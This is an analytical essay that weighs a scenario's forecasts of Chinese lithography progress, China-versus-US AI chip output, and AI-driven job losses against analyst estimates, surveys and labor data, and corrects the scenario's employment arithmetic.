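### What analysts, experts and crowds expect

Analysts at the bank UBS think China could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, but is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that they based this partly on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers. They put China roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before EUV went into mass production. At ASML's pace, China would reach that point in about 2041.

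UBS's DUV estimate of 2028 to 2031 is for when China could make immersion machines in volume, and a 28 nm machine would count. The ASML-based June forecast, which looks several years less optimistic, is for machines that make 7 nm chips on a large scale. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, and TSMC didn't make 7 nm chips commercially until 2018. China could therefore meet the UBS estimate and still not have 7 nm production with its own machines until the mid-2030s.

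A crowd of forecasters was much more optimistic about EUV in late 2024. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether a Chinese organization would make machines before 2030 that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. It excluded prototypes and research machines, so it avoids the weakness of the Metaculus question, and the crowd still gave a 45% chance. Nobody scored the answers, which may have made the forecasters less careful. The answers also came a year before Reuters described how far the Shenzhen prototype was from producing chips.

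In May 2026, the American research organization RAND published *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, which later compared this crowd with a panel of experts. The panel used the Delphi method, in which participants make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly, also titled *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate, although both groups named similar factors. The experts put more weight on how little time China had.

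This is only weak evidence that experts forecast lithography better than crowds. RAND had asked the crowd about two dates, and only the earlier one had passed. That question was whether China would have immersion DUV machines capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and it didn't, since production began only in July. The experts may have been more doubtful about everything, which would also help them on the 2030 question unless China surprises people.

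Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, one of the more optimistic specialists, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The June forecast notes that "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. Even if Patel is right, China could still be a decade away from using EUV in its factories in 2030.

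On this evidence, China will most likely be able to make its own 7 nm DUV machines in the early to mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. Dean's EUV date is still possible, but several things would have to go unusually well at once. Otherwise, Chinese lithography would still be years from catching up in 2034, and his slow branch relies on it having caught up by then.

### What would settle the dates

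The clearest sign would be Chinese fabs using domestic machines to make large numbers of chips for sale. For DUV, the first test is whether Aishengna delivers about 20 machines in 2027 and whether SMIC and the others then order more. Orders alone would be ambiguous, because the government can make fabs buy machines they don't want. Stronger evidence would be a fab moving a domestic machine from testing to the most demanding layers of a chip, or preferring it to an ASML machine it was still allowed to import.

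Published figures for throughput and for how precisely layers line up would help too. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that outsiders had no such figures for Aishengna's machines when production began in 2026. A company with competitive numbers would have good commercial reasons to publish them, though a secretive state project might not. Where the parts come from also matters, because China gains little independence from an assembly plant that stops whenever Japan tightens its export rules.

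If the Shenzhen EUV prototype produced working chips by 2028, the government would have met a target its own engineers doubted, which would be a good reason to move forecasts earlier. A second and third machine built mainly from new Chinese parts would be more informative than a few good chips, because the supply of mirrors salvaged from old ASML machines is limited. A Chinese light source that delivered more than 100 watts into the rest of the machine for weeks at a time would also be much stronger evidence than another 15-watt demonstration.

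If none of this has happened by 2030, EUV mass production in early 2031 will be practically impossible, because fabs would need more than a year just to test the machines. If SMIC is selling large numbers of 7 nm chips printed on Chinese machines by then, the base rates from ASML's history will have predicted slower progress than China made on DUV, and probably slower than it will make on EUV.

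## Whether China could out-produce the US and its allies in computing power

Even with its own lithography machines, China would need a high yield of working chips, fast memory, good chip designs, software that makes full use of the chips, money and electricity. It has plenty of electricity, but it is behind in the other areas, and probably further behind than Dean assumed in the story he posted as romeo.

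### How China catches up in Dean's story

In late 2026, the Chinese government in the story realizes how far its chips trail American ones. It triples its support for the industry, from about $40 billion a year to $120 billion, or 3% of the national budget. By the first half of 2031, China out-produces the United States and its allies in wafers at 7 nm or better. But most of the US and allied wafers are at 2 nm or better, so they still provide twice as much computing power as China's.

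Six years earlier, the gap was tenfold. It has since shrunk by a factor of five, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the remaining twofold gap would close in about 2.5 years, in the second half of 2033.

The slow branch roughly follows this trend. Between 2031 and early 2034, Chinese output of AI chips grows eightfold and output by the US and its allies grows fourfold. Dean says China is ahead by then, but these growth figures only bring it level.

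Chinese companies get more chips because they pay less for each one. In 2034 an American AI company pays $2,500 for an H100-equivalent (as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 chip), and a Chinese company pays $500. American companies spend two to three times as much on chips, but each dollar buys a fifth as much, so they get 40% to 60% as many. If the two sides produce equal amounts, buyers in other countries must be buying about half of the allied chips.

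### What the price advantage depends on

The fivefold price difference has two causes. An H100-equivalent costs $1,000 to make in the allied supply chain and $500 in China, where equipment, workers, robots and energy are cheaper. American companies also pay 2.5 times the manufacturing cost because their suppliers take profits, while Dean assumes that Chinese suppliers make almost no profit.

The table shows how many H100-equivalents American companies could buy for each one that Chinese companies buy, under different assumptions.

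| Assumption | US price | Chinese price | US spends 2 times as much | US spends 3 times as much | US spends 7.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's figures | $2,500 | $500 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| American companies also buy at cost | $1,000 | $500 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Chinese chips cost twice as much to make | $2,500 | $1,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Profit margins matter more here than robots or energy. If American companies also bought chips at cost, they would have at least as many as Chinese companies, even with Chinese factories that cost half as much to run. Margins are also easier to change than manufacturing costs. Google and Amazon already design some of their own AI chips, which lets them avoid paying Nvidia's margin, and a government that feared losing the race could press suppliers to charge less. Selling at cost also has a drawback for China, because the state has to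 fund research that Nvidia pays for out of its profits.

The last column is close to the current spending ratio. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five big American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) puts the ratio for data center spending at 10 to 1 in 2025, up from 5 to 1 in 2022 and 2023. If American companies kept spending more than five times as much as Chinese companies, they would have more chips even at Dean's prices. His result therefore also requires China to close most of the gap in capital spending.

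Cheap robots could help China build factories quickly, but they can't substitute for a machine that nobody in China knows how to make.

### What limits Chinese output now

China starts from further behind than in Dean's story. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents Nvidia would make. Other Chinese designers add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's total. Tom's Hardware reported that one of them, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026 (*Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). But Google's and Amazon's chips also add to the American total.

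One problem is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter chips made the same way will work. Huawei probably had this in mind when it built the Ascend 950 from two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimeters each, rather than the 665-square-millimeter pieces it had used before. By the same calculation, about 35% of the smaller pieces would work.

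Actual yields seem to be low. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that SMIC's yield at 7 nm is 26%, compared with 90% for TSMC. TrendForce estimates a yield of around 20% for SMIC's newest processes. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that one of these, N+3, was good enough for phones but not for data centers, though Huawei still uses it to make the Ascend 950.

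Even with poor yields, SMIC can probably make enough processors for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SMIC could process in 2026. Rhodium Group thinks SMIC could make processors for anywhere from 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, depending on yield and on how much of its capacity Huawei gets.

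The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 use slower memory.

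SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to expand from 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach about 11%.

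Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold in four years. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Nvidia is on course to more than quadruple its output between 2026 and 2028. If it did that again by 2030, Huawei's share would be 3% or 4%, about the same as now.

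As memory becomes less scarce, China's weaker chips become the bigger problem. Nvidia's B300 can do almost seven times as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950. If Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 is right, the B300 costs about twice as much, so it provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. In Dean's scenario for 2034, a dollar buys five times as much arithmetic in China as in America, which would be a 17-fold shift in China's favor in eight years.

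Chinese chips compare better on memory speed, where they about equal US chips per dollar. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating its answer. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and plans to connect 8,192 at a time. This can help with some work, but congestion may slow data traveling between distant chips.

### Software, and the pull of American chips

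Software determines how much of a chip's power a company can use. Nvidia has spent years fixing problems that AI companies found in its software, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites government and media reports that DeepSeek's newest model as of May 2026 was also trained on American chips that the US bans from sale to China.

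Huawei's software could improve, because companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report its faults. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, large training runs on Chinese hardware are already possible. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

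Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip well short of the best, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. But the Chinese government has told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

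Large chip sales to China would still greatly increase its computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that buying 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China computing power that its own factories couldn't supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from repairing restricted machines in Chinese fabs. In August, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defense budget.

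### How much computing power China has

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's electricity use from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Combining this with information about Huawei's chips, it puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger would have matched the world's largest site in August 2024, but the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since.

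A single site is weak evidence about the whole country, especially as so many Chinese companies use foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total, and 2.8 million of the H100-equivalents would be in foreign data centers. China's access to computing power could therefore nearly double in a year even if its own chip industry doesn't catch up.

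These totals are rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compared two estimates made separately by its writers. One, based on a count of chips, was about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, based on the amount of work Chinese AI has to do, was 2.8 million. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that 20% of China's chips are busy at any given time. Its writer thought anything from 10% to 30% was possible, which would put the second estimate between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

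### Does electricity matter?

Dean's story gives China a large advantage in electricity, but a reader of his post thought this hardly mattered. In the reader's example, a chip that needs 1 kilowatt costs $20,000, and running it almost around the clock in Texas would take about $500 worth of solar panels and $3,600 worth of batteries. Together, the panels and batteries cost about a fifth as much as the chip, and China can't stop other countries from buying them. Another reader accepted the calculation but replied that the United States often won't let people build power plants where they are needed within a reasonable time.

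The reply is good, because cheap electricity doesn't help a data center that has to wait years for it. Rhodium Group expects permits, equipment backlogs and queues for grid connections to limit new American supply through 2030. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centers will be short about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028, according to Heffernan.

The cost argument also gets weaker as chips get cheaper. At Dean's 2034 price of $2,500 per H100-equivalent, the reader's $4,100 worth of solar equipment would cost more than the chip. Power would still cost a fifth as much as the chip only if an H100-equivalent needed about an eighth as much electricity by then.

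China, by contrast, has enough power but not enough chips. Rhodium Group estimates that China could power 280 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030, more than twice the projected American capacity. Huawei's current systems use about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so those data centers would provide only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's hardware. Rhodium Group thinks that would still be enough to match the United States, if China had the chips.

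Huang has argued that China can connect four or ten times as many chips because "energy's free". ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that China makes worse chips and fewer of them, so it has no extra chips to connect. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest, but he also estimates that by the end of 2026, all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data center capacity, which suggests otherwise. Electricity could become decisive later, if China solves its chip problems while American companies are still waiting for power.

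### The case for a lasting American lead

In a 2025 essay, *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project defended its forecast of an American lead. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and it expected these shares to change little through 2027. China might narrow the gap by putting most of its chips into one national project, but that project would still have only about 10% of the world's computing power, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company.

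The essay also argues that China can't make up for this with more researchers. In the team's model, a thousand times as much top talent speeds up AI progress only 25-fold, because experiments still need computers. The essay concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times would make very little difference. That seems too strong, because if the same relationship holds at smaller scales, four times the talent would make progress almost twice as fast. But China may not have such an advantage, since American companies recruit from all over the world.

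Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power can grow by itself, because it also produces better algorithms. It cites an estimate that Huawei's output will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Washington also stopped smuggling and the use of foreign data centers, Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would benefit from the rules it recommends. Epoch AI's independent figures support Anthropic's claim about chips, but not necessarily its claim about how far ahead American models would be.

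Both arguments are mainly about the 2020s. The AI Futures Project says China will be in a strong position if AI takes off in the 2030s instead. It thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if export controls stayed as weak as they were in 2025. Strict controls on chipmaking equipment and parts could delay this until the late 2030s.

### The case against complacency

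Rhodium Group agrees that the United States and its allies dominate advanced chips, but warns that their lead depends heavily on suppliers America doesn't control. The best chips need Dutch and Japanese machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, so a quarrel with allies could damage that lead more than a Chinese breakthrough would.

China also controls materials that the allies need. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical minerals and produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the fiber-optic cables that connect AI chips. If the MATCH Act passed, Beijing could retaliate by withholding metals or magnets that chipmaking machines need. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open.

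China's own suppliers are growing. Sales by its five largest makers of chipmaking equipment have grown by about 36% a year since mid-2024, while the five leading foreign companies' sales in China have shrunk slightly. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for this equipment, so Chinese makers are at an early stage of catching up. CXMT's share of the world's capacity for ordinary memory has risen from 10% to more than 16% since 2024, which gives it money and experience it can use to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

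In the worse of Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2035, Washington trades away its export controls, the allies build separate national industries that are too small to compete, and China has its own version of EUV. The scenario is a warning rather than a forecast, but it describes a way China could catch up without its engineers matching Dean's pace unaided, because the United States and its allies make several mistakes at once.

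### If EUV arrives in 2038

If Chinese EUV came in 2038, which is more likely than 2031, and the rest of Dean's schedule slipped by the same seven years, China would draw level in about 2040 instead of 2033. By then, in his slow branch, China would have had superintelligence for five years.

China could keep gaining without EUV by making many more 7 nm chips, but these chips would need more silicon and electricity for the same computing power. If this doubled the Chinese cost to $1,000 per H100-equivalent, American companies spending two to three times as much as Chinese ones would get 0.8 to 1.2 times as many H100-equivalents. China would lose most of its advantage even if its suppliers still made no profit.

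Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it wants to fit as many transistors per square millimeter as a 1.4 nm chip, using much older lithography. China is good at packaging chips, and export controls leave out many of the tools for joining two layers.

But a stacked chip works only if both layers do. With the yields in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, only about 1% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimeter pieces would work. Huawei plans to practice on phone chips first and doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia may sell stacked chips in 2028, made with much better lithography.

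Dean's rate of catch-up is fast even without his early date for EUV. In 2026 Nvidia made about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If China's output grew 30% a year relative to America's from then on, it would draw level in about 2038. In early 2034 China would still be making about a third as much as the US. A war over Taiwan could shrink the American lead much sooner, but growth in Chinese production alone probably won't.

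## How much work is lost, and whether that slows AI down

Chip factories take years to build, but a company that wants AI to do office work needs only a subscription. Jobs could therefore change well before the balance of computing power does. In the story Dean posted under the name romeo, about half of American adults still have a job at the end of 2032. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, only 8% of Americans do paid work by 2036 or 2037, even though a treaty has held AI back for years. Losses on either scale might make voters demand that governments slow AI down, so job losses could also affect the timeline.

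### Counting people out of work

The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The participation rate is the labor force as a share of all adults, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. Together they determine the share of adults in work:

Share in work = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

Suppose that 60 out of 100 adults are in the labor force and 3 of those 60 can't find work. Participation is 60%, unemployment is 5%, and 57 adults have jobs. If 10 of those 57 lose their jobs and give up looking, unemployment rises only to 6%, but the share of adults with jobs falls from 57% to 47%. A scenario in which many people give up on finding a job can therefore have a fairly normal unemployment rate.

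Dean gives figures for all three measures, but his share in work doesn't follow from the other two.

| Year in Dean's story | Unemployment | Participation | Share in work, as Dean states it | Share in work, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 62% | 58% | 59.5% |
| 2028 | 5% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Late 2032 | 10% | 55% | 45% | 49.5% |

He seems to have subtracted the unemployment rate from the participation rate, which would be right only if the unemployment rate were a share of all adults. The mistake hardly matters in 2028, but it makes 2032 look much worse than his assumptions imply. His summary also gives unemployment of 7% to 8% for 2030 to 2032, while the full text gives 10% by 2032. The lower figure may be for the middle of that period.

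Under the formula, the share of people in work falls by ten percentage points in seven years, a loss of about one job in six, or roughly 28 million jobs.

### Half of the tasks, a sixth of the jobs

In Dean's scenario for 2028, AI does more than 10% of the tasks people did in 2024 but accounts for only about 1% of world output, because it is about ten times cheaper than people. Economists measure output by what customers pay, so a spreadsheet made by AI adds a tenth as much to output as one made by a person. Customers can spend the savings on something else, which is one source of new jobs.

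By late 2032, AI revenue is nearly a tenth of 2024 output and AI does about half of the old tasks, so its work is now only about five times cheaper than a person's. Dean doesn't explain the change, but harder tasks probably need more computing power.

AI has taken over half the tasks by then, but only a sixth of the jobs have gone. If tasks correspond roughly to working hours, new work has filled about two-thirds of the time AI freed up. Dean's employment figures depend heavily on this implied assumption. If new work filled only a third of the time, the share of people in work would fall to about 40%.

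The totals also understate how many people have to change jobs. By 2028, about 8% of Americans have lost a job to AI in the previous four years, and about 5% have found one in an industry that AI created or enlarged, such as data center construction. Many of those who lost jobs now do less skilled work for less pay. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point, but Dean expects the people who lost out to get much more attention than the people who gained.

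### When cheaper work means more work

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, people who expect mass unemployment assume that within about a decade AI will be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar jobs, that employers will adopt it quickly and lay off large numbers of people, and that the economy will not create enough new jobs to replace the old ones.

The last premise depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI takes over half the work of preparing a tax return, at a tenth of the cost of human labor. If labor was the only expense, the price can fall by 45%. Each return now takes half as much human work, so all the staff keep their jobs only if customers order twice as many returns. That is unlikely because few people need more than one, but customers might well buy twice as much software if its price fell by a similar amount.

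The more of the work AI does, the more orders have to rise to keep the same number of people employed. If AI does 90% of the work, the price can fall by 81%, but orders would have to rise tenfold to save the jobs. If AI does all of it, no increase in orders would save them.

Any tasks that AI can't do therefore become very important. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar asks which tasks only people will be able to do for a long time, perhaps forever. Such tasks are bottlenecks because a company that gets everything else cheaply still has to pay somebody to do them.

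*Plan A* assumes that few of these bottlenecks remain by the mid-2030s. By then, AI matches top human experts at almost everything, and robots do much of the physical work. In Dean's story, AI in late 2032 still can't do all of a programmer's job. This difference explains why jobs disappear faster in *Plan A*, even though its treaty delays superintelligence. AI well short of superintelligence is enough to replace most workers.

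Even if enough new jobs appear, people have to be able to move into them. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may need to change occupations. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential.

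Dean's 8% would be about 22 million adults in four years, twice McKinsey's central estimate in less than half the time. A clerk who needs a two-year nursing course can't finish it in six months, even if hospitals are hiring.

Layoffs could also cause more layoffs. *AI doomsday?* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a thought experiment set in 2028 in which laid-off workers spend less, so other businesses lose sales and cut staff too. In Dean's story, this doesn't happen, and world output grows by an average of 6% a year. Which outcome is right depends on who gets the money that companies save on wages. Wealthy shareholders usually spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, so lower prices, new investment or government payments would have to replace the lost spending.

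### How well AI does ordinary work

Benchmarks mostly test coding and mathematics, which are a small part of paid work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on more than 6,600 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalog of what each occupation involves. They collected about 12,000 written examples of these tasks and gave each to five of 41 models. Workers with experience of the job then made more than 60,000 evaluations, scoring each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without editing.

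Across all the models, 60% of the answers were usable without edits. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Making a task ten times as long lowered AI's success rate by less than seven percentage points, whereas in METR's software tests AI does much worse as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI's ability improves gradually across almost all kinds of work. If so, workers would have some years of warning, but few occupations would be unaffected.

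If the trend continues, AI will produce usable answers to 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, because progress in computing power or algorithms may slow.

The test is also easier than a real job. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time, which excludes the work least suited to it. Each example stands alone, while an employee has to remember last month's decisions and notice when a client is unhappy. At those success rates, an AI that did ten tasks a day would still produce at least one unusable piece of work on somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of days, and someone would have to find it.

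Still, AI can do most written work in the projection two years before it does half of all work in Dean's story. If both are roughly right, slow adoption and physical tasks will protect more jobs than AI's mistakes will. A better test would be to let AI do an entire job for several months and count the hours other people spend checking and fixing its work. If those hours were only a few percent of the job, employers would have a strong reason to stop hiring people for it.

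### The workers nobody hired

If AI has affected employment so far, it has mostly affected people at the start of their careers. Some jobs, such as software development and customer service, are more exposed to AI because they involve many tasks it could do. Payroll records for millions of American workers show that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The 19% is a comparison between two groups of young workers, so it doesn't mean that one in five lost a job.

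Recent graduates show a similar pattern. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) estimated each college major's exposure to AI from the jobs its recent graduates took before AI spread, so graduates who later avoided exposed jobs couldn't distort the measure. They found that the share of new graduates from the most exposed majors who found work fell at first by five percentage points, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

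The broadest estimate is from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes its main results. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had followed their 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the gap arose mostly because people were not hired, rather than because they lost their jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

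RAISE US has some stake in the answer because it works with AI companies, state governors and employers to retrain workers (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026). But its report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

The timing supports that caution. In data from millions of LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to enter jobs exposed to AI, and the gap opened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. After its release, graduates whose courses covered more of the work AI can do had higher starting pay and shorter job searches. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI doesn't appear to be why the job market for young graduates is weakening. It notes that as recently as 2017, a larger share of them worked in jobs that don't require a degree.

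AI probably explains some of the shortfall, since higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously hurt a 23-year-old programmer and spare a 45-year-old one. But employers who want fewer staff for any reason often start by hiring fewer beginners. Comparing companies in the same industry that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late would help separate the causes. So would hiring data from after interest rates fall. If companies then hire young people for most jobs but not for those exposed to AI, AI will be the best explanation left.

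Even if AI caused the entire shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, it would have lowered the share of American adults in work by only about half a percentage point. In Dean's story, that share falls by two and a half points by 2028, so job losses would have to speed up several-fold to match it.

They might also happen less visibly than he expects. If a career lasts about 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Employers could therefore cut one job in six over seven years, as in Dean's story, without dismissing anyone, by not replacing workers who retire. The entire loss would then fall on people looking for their first job.

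### What economists expect from very capable AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

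Even in that scenario, the median economist expected participation to fall only from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of this decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. In Dean's story, participation falls to 55% in 2032, 18 years earlier, with less capable AI.

*Plan A* gives AI and robots roughly the same abilities in the mid-2030s and has 92% of Americans without paid work, but the economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 extends no lower than 45.5%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in the full study that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it will arrive. So better benchmarks alone won't settle the matter, because two people can agree on what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still disagree by tens of millions about how many jobs will be lost.

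Like Narayanan and Kapoor, some of the economists expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. Others pointed out that companies need years to build power plants and robot factories. These are good reasons to doubt that many jobs will disappear by 2030, but much weaker reasons to doubt it by 2050. After 20 years of robots that outperform people at nearly all physical work, most of the 55% would need jobs in which customers want a human or the law requires one.

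*Plan A* has the opposite weakness. It assumes that employers across the country, including hospitals and courts, will reorganize around AI within a few years, and there is no evidence in the hiring data so far that they can move that fast. A possible reply is that by then AI would manage the reorganization itself.

The first companies to have AI that can do whole jobs should provide the best evidence. If they keep most of their staff and sell far more, that will support the economists' view. If they grow quickly with very few people, and the workers they don't need are still out of work or much worse paid two years later, that will support *Plan A*'s view. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is a good national measure, because retirement and college hardly affect it.

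### Worry, and what people vote on

In Dean's scenario, 4% of Americans call AI the country's most important issue in 2028, up from about 0.5% in 2025. By the 2032 election, it is the top issue.

Far more people than that are already worried. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,000 Americans, 71% feared that AI would put people out of work permanently. The America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump, cites the poll in *AI and the Labor Market* but argues that American workers are benefiting from AI. In a late-2025 survey reported in Jobs for the Future's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026), more workers said AI did harm than said it did good, the reverse of a year earlier. The share who were optimistic about AI's effect on workers fell by ten percentage points to 39%.

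People's detailed expectations are milder than their fears. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes an August 2026 survey of more than 10,000 Americans about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how easily workers would find new jobs. The typical answers implied unemployment of around 5% in 2030. About 10% of respondents gave answers in line with Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five of the people who do such work are unemployed.

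Some politicians use much higher figures. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89% of fast food and counter jobs. The office got these numbers by asking ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of the political mood than of future job losses.

A worry changes elections only if voters care about it more than about prices, health care or immigration. The November 2026 midterms suggest that AI hadn't reached that point. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. But the news site Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which Transformer thinks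 makes strong AI laws much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign them.

AI's place in this campaign is closer to what Dean describes for 2028 than for 2025, so politics may be moving a little faster than in his story. Voters also reacted to issues besides jobs, and a campaign against electricity bills leads to different laws than a campaign against layoffs. The polls worth watching ask people to name the most important issue without giving them a list, since almost anyone will agree that they're worried about AI when an interviewer brings it up.

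### Laws about firing, and money for people without work

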